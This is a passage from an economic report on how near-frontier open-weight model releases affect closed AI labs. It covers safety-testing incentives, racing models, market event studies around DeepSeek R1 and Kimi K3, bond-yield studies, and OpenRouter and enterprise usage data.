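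If the newcomer also has to meet a standard, the amount of data it needs depends on how much weaker that standard is than the incumbent's. With settings based on language models, halving the difference between the two standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by nearly eight, or by about fifteen when the difference is already small.

A start-up that publishes its weights may benefit from this kind of leniency, at least until it has enough users to attract attention. But Jagadeesan and colleagues study how easily newcomers can enter while holding the established company's standard fixed. They show that the stricter standard reduces a closed lab's performance advantage, which gives the lab a motive to relax it. Whether the lab would do so depends on how badly a safety failure would damage it.

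Regulators could respond by setting a minimum level of safety, but a weak minimum imposed on the wrong company can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, and then the specialist invests more.

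In a simplified version of the model, revenue equals the safety level of the final product, the two companies split that revenue evenly, and each pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.375.

If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below its current 1.0, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.9 alone. Safety then falls to 0.9, the developer's earnings rise to 0.45, and the specialist's fall to 0.045. If the regulator instead requires 0.55 from the developer and 1.1 from the final product, safety rises to 1.1 and each company earns about 0.40. Neither company would have invested that much on its own, but each gains from the investment the other is required to make.

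Tsoy finds no such backfiring, probably because of when the contract is negotiated. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing in safety, so it gets paid for saving the firms effort even when a rule fixes the final safety level. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer agrees its share of the revenue before investing, so it gains nothing from extra care once a rule fixes that level. Open weights could make the riskier kind of rule more common, because a regulator can reach a local bank that uses a model more easily than a foreign developer that published it.

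### Testing time and the length of the lead

A shorter lead over open-weight models reduces the time available for safety testing more directly than it reduces the safety budget. In a hypothetical example, a lab's finished model earns money until an open-weight equal appears, and thorough testing takes three months. Testing uses up a quarter of the selling period if the equal appears twelve months after the model is finished, and three-quarters if it appears after four.

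Testing costs $300 million in lost sales either way, but with a shorter selling period there is less revenue for it to protect. Suppose that an untested model has a 30% chance of failing so badly that the lab has to withdraw it immediately, and that a tested model never fails. The lab's expected revenue is then:

| Time until an open equal appears | Release immediately | Test for three months first |
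|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $840 million | $900 million |
| 4 months | $280 million | $100 million |

On these figures, testing pays only if an equally capable open-weight model is more than ten months away. If that model is four months away, testing still pays if a failure would also do more than $600 million of damage to the lab's other business. Testing also pays if the rival can catch up only by copying the lab's model after release, because testing then doesn't shorten the time the lab has to sell the model, and the lab earns the full $400 million.

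Analysts measure lead times from the closed model's release, so their figures exclude any testing before then. Testing during training doesn't use up selling time either. The lab's own next model can also end the selling period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that leading developers release models every two to three months. At that pace, a lab can test a model for three months only if it has others on sale in the meantime. The paper also finds that developers would release less often if they set their release dates together to maximise joint profit.

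*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses a similar choice for two firms, each of which can release its model now or test it first and release later. Suppose that each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that testing would reveal any fault, and that a failure costs 4.5 times what a safe model earns in one period. Releasing an untested model then has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 − (0.2 × 4.5) = −0.1, so two firms acting together would both test.

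A firm that releases first, however, keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. If there is a 72% chance that both models are safe, being first is worth 0.72 times the share it keeps above one half:

- If the first firm keeps 70% of the market, being first is worth 0.144. Both firms release without testing, whatever they expect the other to do.
- If it keeps 60%, being first is worth 0.072, which isn't enough to make a firm release early alone. But if one firm does, the other follows, because sharing the market halves its expected loss to 0.05.
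- If it keeps 55%, being first is worth 0.036, and both firms test.

The middle case could describe a closed lab whose open-weight rival is certain to publish early. The lab would have tested if its rival had, but now does better by rushing. But when customers can easily switch to a free model, the first developer to release has a harder time keeping them, and so gains less by rushing.

If rivals build on the same weights or distil from the same model, their models are more likely to be safe or unsafe together. Choi and colleagues find that this similarity makes a rush to release more likely when testing is accurate, since the first firm more often faces a rival whose market share is worth taking. When testing is poor, similarity can instead lead a firm to hold back and learn from what happens to its rival's model. An open-weight model would be especially easy to learn from because anyone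 can examine it.

### Safety as a selling point

A free open model could also give a closed lab a reason to spend more on safety. If the two models are equally capable, the lab has to charge for something else, such as safety. Suppose a bank expects failures to cost it $300,000 a year with the free model and $100,000 with the closed one. It would pay up to $200,000 a year more for the closed model. In the example based on Tsoy's model, the provider can still charge a small fee after the open release only because of its extra safety training, so a lab in that position has a strong reason not to cut that training.

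CNAS, a think tank in Washington, expects that AI companies' different commercial strategies could lead customers to demand either more safety and security or less (CNAS 2026).

The argument works only if the bank knows the difference in expected losses before it signs the contract. That difference is hard to estimate when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a customer would need to see about 30,000 representative tasks without a failure. A customer who cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one will pay both the same, and the careless lab has lower costs. Independent audits and public records of incidents would help. So would a contract in which the lab agrees to pay for failures, because that promise is cheaper for a lab whose model is safe.

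The customer also has to know how much of the safety comes from the model itself. If the bank could make the free model equally safe by spending $50,000 on filters and extra training, it would pay at most $50,000 more for the closed one, not $200,000.

Even a well-informed customer pays only to avoid its own losses. A bank will pay to keep account details from leaking, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop other users from attacking someone else. The law could create that reason by making companies liable for such harm. In Tsoy's model, however, moving existing liability from customer firms to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Adding new liability increases safety spending if better training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and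 safety spending falls.

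## How stock and bond markets reacted

Economic models can't determine how much profit a near-frontier open release takes from a closed lab, but investors with their own money at stake had to estimate it within days of the DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 releases. A share price is roughly what buyers will pay today for a company's expected future profits, so the change in price after a release is a rough measure of the profit that investors expect the release to add or remove.

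### How an event study works

An event study compares asset prices just before and just after a dated piece of news. Prices usually move even without the news, so analysts subtract the change they would have expected anyway. Suppose a chipmaker's shares normally move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and that after an open release the market falls 2% and the chipmaker's shares fall 7%. The market's fall accounts for 3 percentage points of the drop. The other 4 points are the abnormal return, which the release might explain.

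The release explains that part only if investors learned of it during the window, 4% is large compared with the share price's usual swings, and no other news about the company arrived at the same time. A longer window captures late reactions but also more unrelated news.

No calculation can rule out other news as the cause of a price move around a single release. Averaging over many releases helps, because unrelated news pushes prices up around some releases and down around others. If such news typically moves a price by 2% around a release, the average over 25 separate releases will typically be off by only 0.4% (2% divided by the square root of 25). Averaging works only if other price-moving news does not systematically arrive at the same time as the releases, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) state in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

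### R1 and K3 compared

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the R1 and K3 releases. Each figure is the change in closing price from the first date to the last, so the R1 window covers one trading day and the K3 window covers two.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
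| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

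The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. In 2025 the losses were mainly at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, and other chip companies. In 2026 the largest losses were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Taboga doesn't adjust these returns for the market and warns against reading them as the effects of the releases. Subtracting index returns, a crude adjustment, sharpens the contrast between R1 and K3. Nvidia fell 14.0 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 after R1, but only 1.5 points more after K3. Compared with the chip index, it did 7.9 points worse after R1 and 1.2 points better after K3. Nvidia is a large part of both indices, so the subtraction also removes some of any effect the releases had on it. Even so, there is little sign that investors saw K3 as bad news for Nvidia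 in particular.

The R1 window opens four days after DeepSeek published the model. Taboga chose it because market commentary placed the reaction there, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. A delayed reaction is plausible, since public attention also peaked late, on 27 January, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By then, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. But a window chosen because prices fell in it is certain to show a fall, so the choice makes the R1 result look somewhat stronger than it is.

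### Fewer chips, or one more supplier

Taboga interprets the release of DeepSeek's R1 as news about how much computing AI needs. If training was as cheap as DeepSeek reported, chipmakers would sell less, but the companies that buy chips would lose little. Amazon and Meta did rise slightly, while Nvidia lost a sixth of its value.

K3 came with no such claim about training costs, and its price was close to that of closed models. Taboga's interpretation is that investors learned customers had another credible supplier at the existing price. That is worst for a developer with a similar model and little else to sell. Until K3 appeared, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open model that accepted images and video directly. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish good open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares fell only slightly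 or rose.

This fits the figures well, but the contrast between the two episodes is weaker than it looks. Taboga has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, so it is unclear whether R1 would have caused similar losses at such companies. Their losses in 2026 may also have had other causes. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, which may have drawn money away from its rivals.

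Investors were still worried about chips in 2026. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, attributes the fall in chip shares to fear that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive computing power. That was also the explanation for the market's reaction to R1. Investors in China drew the opposite conclusion. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), a news story from the following Monday, reports that shares in SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 5.4% that day. Buyers expected more competition among AI developers to increase spending on infrastructure.

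Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so Taboga measures the direct effect on closed labs using two futures contracts. These trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and let traders bet on what each company will be worth when it lists. OpenAI's contract fell 5.0%, 1.9 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100. Anthropic's fell 1.8%, less than the Nasdaq 100. Taken at face value, these moves suggest that traders expected K3 to do modest harm to OpenAI and no particular harm to Anthropic. But few people may trade these contracts, and Taboga cautions that their returns are not comparable with those of ordinary shares.

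Anthropic's investors include Alphabet and Amazon, and OpenAI's include Microsoft and Amazon. The share prices of these three companies are a poor guide to the labs' value because the stakes are small next to the rest of their business. If a stake made up 5% of a company's value, a 20% fall in the lab's value would lower the company's by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily moves.

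### Other news in July 2026

Companies were reporting quarterly results during both windows. The K3 window also overlapped with a general repricing of chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news can offset the effect of a release as well as add to it, so Taboga does not treat the falls even as upper limits on the releases' effects.

Chip stocks were already falling sharply before K3's release. The chip index dropped 4.7% on 7 July, according to *全球人工智能芯片板块剧烈震荡* (2026) from the Chinese news site 新浪网 (Sina). InternetUA reported that the index lost about 10% in the week of K3's release. It fell 5.8% in Taboga's window, so it must have fallen about 4.5% earlier that week.

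Most of the fall in the window came on 16 July, when the index lost 4.29%. *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), a report on that day's trading by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ), gives reasons unrelated to Moonshot. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, had raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and investors doubted that spending on this scale could last. Alphabet lost 4.44%, about two-thirds of its loss in Taboga's table, after reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by several months.

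The chip index fell only another 1.6% on Friday 17 July, judging by the figures for the two days together. Taboga dates K3's release to 16 July, while *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* dates it to the Friday, perhaps because of time zones. If American investors could first trade on the news on Friday, most of the index's two-day fall came too early for K3 to have caused it.

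The fall was also unremarkable for July, when the index closed at least 4% up or down on nearly half of trading days, according to 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！* (2026). The report attributes investors' doubts about chips partly to cheap open models and closer scrutiny of technology companies' spending plans. It adds that the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell billions of dollars of technology shares to repay lenders as its holdings lost value.

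The evidence of a market reaction is stronger for R1 than for K3. Taboga lists only one confounder for R1, earnings season, and the loss was concentrated in the companies that the news should have affected most. Reuters reported Nvidia's fall as a record loss of market value. That fall was probably linked to R1, though the exact size of the effect is unknown. The evidence is too weak to say that K3 affected American chip shares.

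### Headlines about trillions

Some headlines attributed enormous losses to K3. One in TechTimes, which Taboga cites on other points, said it had wiped $3.3 trillion from chip stocks. A 5.8% fall would equal $3.3 trillion only if the companies had been worth about $57 trillion beforehand. By 17 July the index was about 23% below its June record, and a fall of that size would equal $3.3 trillion if the companies had started at about $14 trillion. The figure may therefore include everything chip stocks had lost since June.

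新浪网's *Kimi K3发布让华尔街蒸发3.2万亿元！* (2026) reports a loss of 3.2 trillion Chinese yuan, or about $470 billion, across American AI shares. That total is believable for those days, although the article attributes all of it to K3.

*Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* quotes an analyst at the broker IG, who said that the firm's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. The futures' falls of 5.0% and 1.8% would add up to that much only if the two labs were together worth more than $6 trillion. Either IG's estimates fell by a much larger percentage than the futures did, or they started from far higher values. Neither lab has listed shares to check these figures against, so they don't deserve much confidence.

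*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports the best-known figure from 2025, a loss of nearly $600 billion in Nvidia's market value. This is consistent with a 17% fall for a company worth about $3.5 trillion. Shareholders bore this loss. A fall in market value costs a company money only when it next sells shares, or if lenders and customers lose confidence in it.

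### How far shares recovered

American technology shares soon began rising again after the fall in January 2025. InternetUA links the recovery to very large AI investments announced by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Nvidia's later sales offered little evidence that the world needed fewer chips.

In 2026, chip shares fell further at first. The index ended July down 21%, its worst month since October 2008, despite a rebound of 8.3% in two days at the end of the month. By 12 August it had closed at 12,399, as 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *费城半导体指数，即将重回技术性牛市* (2026). That was nearly 19% above its low but still about 16% below its June record. The reported percentages imply that the index stood at about 12,000 on 15 July, so it had regained everything it lost in the K3 window within four weeks.

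The recovery doesn't prove that investors had been wrong about K3, because the recovery, like the fall, may have had several causes. By then investors had received other news, including strong results from several AI infrastructure companies and a mild report on American inflation. But a company that cut its budget in mid-July because of its share price would have had much less reason to do so a month later.

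### Bond yields around 47 releases

Studies that cover many releases don't depend on a single day of market losses. The most detailed ones use bonds rather than shares. A government bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, and its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. When the price rises, the yield falls. Traders measure changes in yields in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so a move from 4.25% to 4.15% is a fall of 10 basis points. For a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, that fall means the price has risen by about 3%.

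Standard theory predicts that long-term bond yields will rise after news of faster AI progress, whether investors expect AI to make everyone much richer or fear that it will kill everyone. In both cases, they have less reason to save, so they buy fewer bonds and yields rise.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. In the 2025 version of their paper, long-term US bond yields fell after major releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. A July 2026 version covers 30 release dates up to December 2025, all for closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points on average. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

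Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was luck by repeating the calculation with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, which most economists would not count as firm evidence.

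*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the 2025 study to open-weight models. It covers 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. Each window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, about six weeks, because news of a model can leak early and investors may take time to understand it. In the median case, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around a closed release and rose by about 10 around an open one. In the pooled sample, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

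Windows this long overlap a great deal. OpenAI published its open-weight GPT-OSS models on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so the two windows share 29 of their 31 trading days. Björkegren deals with this by splitting each day's change in yield into parts:

daily change = usual drift + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + everything else

The method estimates an effect for each day in the window around a release, separately for open and closed releases, and then adds up each set of effects from the first day to the last. Where windows overlap, a day gets a contribution from each release. For example, a day could fall three days after an open release and five days before a closed one. The method assumes that these effects add together and that releases of the same kind have the same effect.

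By this method the gap is wider, at 30.4 basis points. Fifteen days after a closed release, the 30-year yield was 17.6 basis points lower than its usual drift would suggest, and after an open release it was 12.8 basis points higher. The gap and the fall around closed releases are both fairly clear statistically. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in several of Björkegren's checks it is hard to tell apart from the trend.

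By the day before release, yields had already fallen 12.2 points for closed models, compared with a rise of 4.7 points for open ones. Leaks could explain the larger early move for closed models, since outside testers often see them before release. But the same pattern would appear if labs happened to release closed models while yields were falling for other reasons.

The windows around the 47 releases overlap, so the effective sample is smaller than 47. The period contains only about 700 trading days, enough for about 23 windows that don't overlap, and a typical day falls within the windows of two releases. Björkegren excluded releases in pairs, one open and one closed, and the gap remained, though in some cases it was no longer statistically significant. The gap also remained with controls for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

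It is also unclear how far the two papers agree. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, but Björkegren's pooled effect is close to zero. Björkegren's sample has more open-weight developers, including Alibaba and Mistral, and ends earlier. Either the additional developers or the earlier end date might explain the difference, but nobody has yet resolved it.

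Björkegren also grouped the releases by how far each model was from the frontier and found no meaningful difference in how yields moved. Many of the open releases were small models that no closed lab would have feared, so the closeness of the competition does not seem to explain why yields moved.

### Why would open and closed releases move yields in opposite directions?

Even the fall around closed releases has several possible explanations. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowers either investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the change would total 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

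Good news about AI could lower bond yields if the profits go to wealthy households that save much of what they receive, because those households would buy more bonds. It could also make American government debt safer, so that investors would accept a lower yield on it. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. By official budget estimates, a slowdown in productivity growth of 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts against the idea that investors see the debt as safer.

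These explanations for the fall in yields around closed releases don't easily account for the rise around open ones. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so a productivity gain from either should help the government's finances. Björkegren suggests that open models lead more companies to invest in their own AI. If those companies borrow to do it, the extra demand for credit pushes yields up. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or more danger, or the timing might be a coincidence. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

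None of them is about the profits of closed labs. Higher yields raise borrowing costs for everyone, including labs building data centres on credit, but a rise of 10 basis points adds only $10 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of debt.

### Shares around many releases

Share prices should be a better guide to profits than government bonds, but they show no clear pattern across many releases. Björkegren found hints that large American technology companies' shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024. In the full sample, the difference shrank to about zero for the S&P 500, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Few of these estimates were statistically significant. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia around the closed releases they studied.

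A larger effect appears among companies that use AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures each company's exposure by how closely its share price follows growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to more than 400 models. In the five days around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. About half of that gap remained after adjustment for other known influences on returns. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect.

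This suggests that investors care more about releases from leading developers than about releases from other developers. But the leading group includes Meta and DeepSeek as well as closed labs, so the result does not separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones. The companies studied are also ones whose shares rise and fall with AI use, and a retailer among them may gain from the cheap models that hurt a closed lab.

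### From share prices to safety budgets

Share prices suggest that investors expected Nvidia to earn less after R1, at least for a while, and Zhipu and MiniMax to earn much less after K3. The futures suggest that OpenAI's value fell only slightly after K3. These conclusions are uncertain because a share can also fall when investors demand a higher return for risk, even if they expect the same profits.

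A lower valuation could affect a lab's spending when it needs to raise money. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion raises $20 billion by selling shares (invented figures), which means giving up 4% of the company. If its value falls by 5%, as OpenAI's contract did, it has to give up 4.2%, which is little reason to dismiss safety staff. If its value falls by 35%, as Zhipu's did, it has to give up 6.2%, and its managers might well look for savings. On this evidence, other publishers of open-weight models came under more financial pressure after K3 than the closed labs did.

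Share prices are almost useless for tracking safety spending. A price reflects the profit investors expect after all costs, and safety is only one of those costs. If an open release reduces a lab's revenue by $100 million a year and investors expect the lab to cut safety spending by the same amount, expected profit and the share price stay the same, even though the safety budget has shrunk. If investors expect the lab to protect its safety budget, the price falls. Investors could also welcome the cuts or fear that they will lead to an expensive accident, and the price would reflect only the net effect of those views.

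The time a lab spends testing a model before release is even harder to see in market prices. If a lab releases its next model a month early to respond to an open rival, it may earn more, and its value may rise because it tested less.

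## What prices and usage data show

Unlike share prices, usage figures and price lists record what customers and labs did after an open release. They help show whether closed labs lose customers or cut prices, which is the first step by which a release could affect a safety budget, but they do not measure safety spending.

### Developers on OpenRouter

Labs rarely publish their sales by model, so researchers rely heavily on data from the marketplace OpenRouter. Developers buy credit there and name a model in each request, which OpenRouter passes to a company that hosts that model. OpenRouter charges the host's price plus a fee of about 5%, and publishes how many tokens each model processes.

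Taboga used this data to separate the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from everything else on the platform, most of it open-weight:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four labs | Everything else | Share of the four labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

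The closed models lost share but not use. Their weekly tokens grew nearly 40-fold in eighteen months, while everything else grew more than 200-fold.

The fall in the four labs' share doesn't match the timing of either famous release, DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3. Their share barely moved in the year after R1. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, and K3 appeared only four days before the last week in the table. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that Chinese open models already had more than half of the traffic in June. DeepSeek led with 3 trillion tokens a day, helped by V4 Flash, which Tunguz estimates is roughly 90% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cheap models that were good enough for easier tasks seem to have taken the share, rather than a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price.

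The shift has not reversed since. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens as gap to frontier*, a summary of Mozilla's report written after K3's release, says the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all had open weights. In a snapshot from Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens he could classify.

Token shares exaggerate closed labs' loss of revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so its average token cost about seven times as much as one from other providers. Sacra reports that OpenRouter's own income per token fell about 60% as traffic moved to cheaper models, while volume nearly tripled between March and June. If both figures cover the same months, total spending on the platform still rose by up to a fifth.

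OpenRouter's users are also unusually ready to switch. They can move to another model by changing a name in the request, without a new contract. Many are start-ups and app developers, and nearly half of the tokens in late 2025 went to programming. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes businesses turning to the platform because their AI bills were rising, and puts its traffic at around 2% of global use. Microsoft's comparable service alone processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. OpenRouter took most of that year to process as many.

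Part of the fall in closed models' share may therefore come from new customers choosing open models rather than existing customers switching. Suppose a platform handles ten tokens, six of them on closed models, and newcomers looking for savings add another ten, all on open models. The closed share drops from 60% to 30% although no existing customer has switched. The data can also understate the use of open models, because it leaves out companies that run them on their own hardware.

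### Larger companies

Surveys of larger companies showed almost the opposite in 2025. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm with stakes in Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). Companies' spending on model access had risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, and closed models ran 87% of their workloads (The National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*). Only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider.

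By December, the open share had fallen further, to 11% from 19% a year earlier, according to the website State of AI, which draws on Menlo's survey of 495 decision-makers. Chinese open models accounted for 1%. So in the year after R1, open models lost share among the customers that matter most to closed labs. Tully and colleagues attribute the decline to slower progress at Western open-weight developers.

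OpenAI lost customers in this period mainly to other closed labs. Menlo's mid-2025 figures gave Anthropic 32% of the enterprise market and OpenAI 25%, down from 50% in 2023. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the venture firm a16z, still put OpenAI far ahead, with about 56% of spending, but it also showed Anthropic and Google gaining. Spending on all three grew strongly. The two surveys differ enough that the exact shares in both should be treated with caution. a16z also has a stake in OpenRouter.

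The enterprise evidence for 2026 is thinner and less favourable to closed labs. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to the payments company Ramp, as companies were becoming alarmed at the cost of AI. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In September, the technology blog DSHR (2026) wrote that companies were strictly limiting employees' spending on tokens, and that American models were losing enterprise market share to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models. It cites an analysis by Luz Ding, Spe Chen and Hayley Warren.

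If that is right, the shift on OpenRouter has begun to reach larger customers. But spending limits reduce a closed lab's sales even when nobody switches, so a slowdown in sales would not by itself show that open models caused it.

### How much revenue was exposed in 2025

The most careful attempt to measure why customers stayed with closed models comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They combined OpenRouter's daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 with test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Open models cost roughly a sixth as much on average and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. (The paper also gives summer averages of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a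 ratio of eight, because it averages those prices differently.)

Some customers paid more for a model that scored worse. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue looked for such cases in every week of the summer. Where an open model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, they calculated how much users would have saved if all of the closed model's tokens had gone to it. In the median version of the calculation, the platform's users would have saved 70.6% of their spending. Applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for model access in 2025, that rate implies savings of $24.8 billion a year. Other market estimates and matching rules give savings of $20 billion to $48 billion.

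The same number roughly measures how much of a closed lab's revenue is at risk. If customers had cared only about price and test scores, most of what they spent on closed models would have gone elsewhere.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It extrapolates from less than 1% of the market. It also assumes that an open model would use as many tokens as the closed one it replaces, although open models can be wordy, as K3 is. At a sixth of the price per token, an open model saves 83% if it uses the same number of tokens and 67% if it uses twice as many. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model, so not all of the estimated savings required an open one.

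Nagle and Yue also estimated the reverse case, in which open models vanished and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more in total. Open models were therefore saving their users little in mid-2025, mainly because they had so few users. The estimate assumes closed prices would stay the same, so it leaves out any downward pressure that open models were already putting on those prices.

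### How use responds to price and ability

Demirer and colleagues compared models with the same score on Artificial Analysis' index and found open ones about 90% cheaper. The journal version (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) gives the same figure. If customers respond much to price, a discount that large should win open models most of the market.

Developers do respond to price when the product is identical. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily token use as competing hosts changed their prices for the same open model. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a host charging 10% less serves about 12% more tokens. Part of this response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts unless a developer chooses a host.

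The link between price and use looks far weaker across different models. *State of AI* (2026), a separate study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. But better models usually cost more and attract more users, which hides some of the effect of price. Nagle and Yue adjusted for both price and test scores and still found that open models had 63–88% less use than comparable closed ones, although the result was no longer statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Nobody has a convincing estimate of how many customers leave a closed lab when an open model gets cheaper or better, which is the figure that matters most to the lab.

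Demirer and colleagues tracked how usage changed after new models were released. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. This suggests that Anthropic's customers wanted the best Claude and had little interest in models from other companies that were nearly as good. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seemed to bring in new use without displacing other models.

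Open models gained share in the first half of 2025. One chart in the paper shows them rising from about 25% of tokens in January to 45% in August, though its introduction says they stayed below 30%, and Nagle and Yue's figures for the same summer support the lower number. By December they were back at 25%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to closed coding models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was fast and cheap. A closed lab with low prices could evidently take business from open models as well as from Google and Anthropic.

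Customers need more capable models for some jobs than for others. Programmers used the most capable models on average, while people translating text used much weaker ones and paid about $0.17 per million input tokens. In December 2025, nine-tenths of all tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Closed labs are therefore most likely to lose sales where customers send simple work to an expensive model out of habit. The growth of cheap Chinese models in 2026 is consistent with customers moving that work first.

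### What holds customers, and who left anyway

Taboga lists the complementary assets that a closed lab sells along with its model: software that gives the model its instructions and handles failures, tools such as web search and code execution, enough hardware to answer quickly, and promises about security, uptime and support. Publishing a model's weights supplies none of these. Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity.

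Switching models also costs money. A company that has built a coding agent into its systems has to redo the permissions, software integrations, prompts and internal tests it had tuned to one model. In Microsoft's data, more than half of companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest gave more than 90% of their work to one model.

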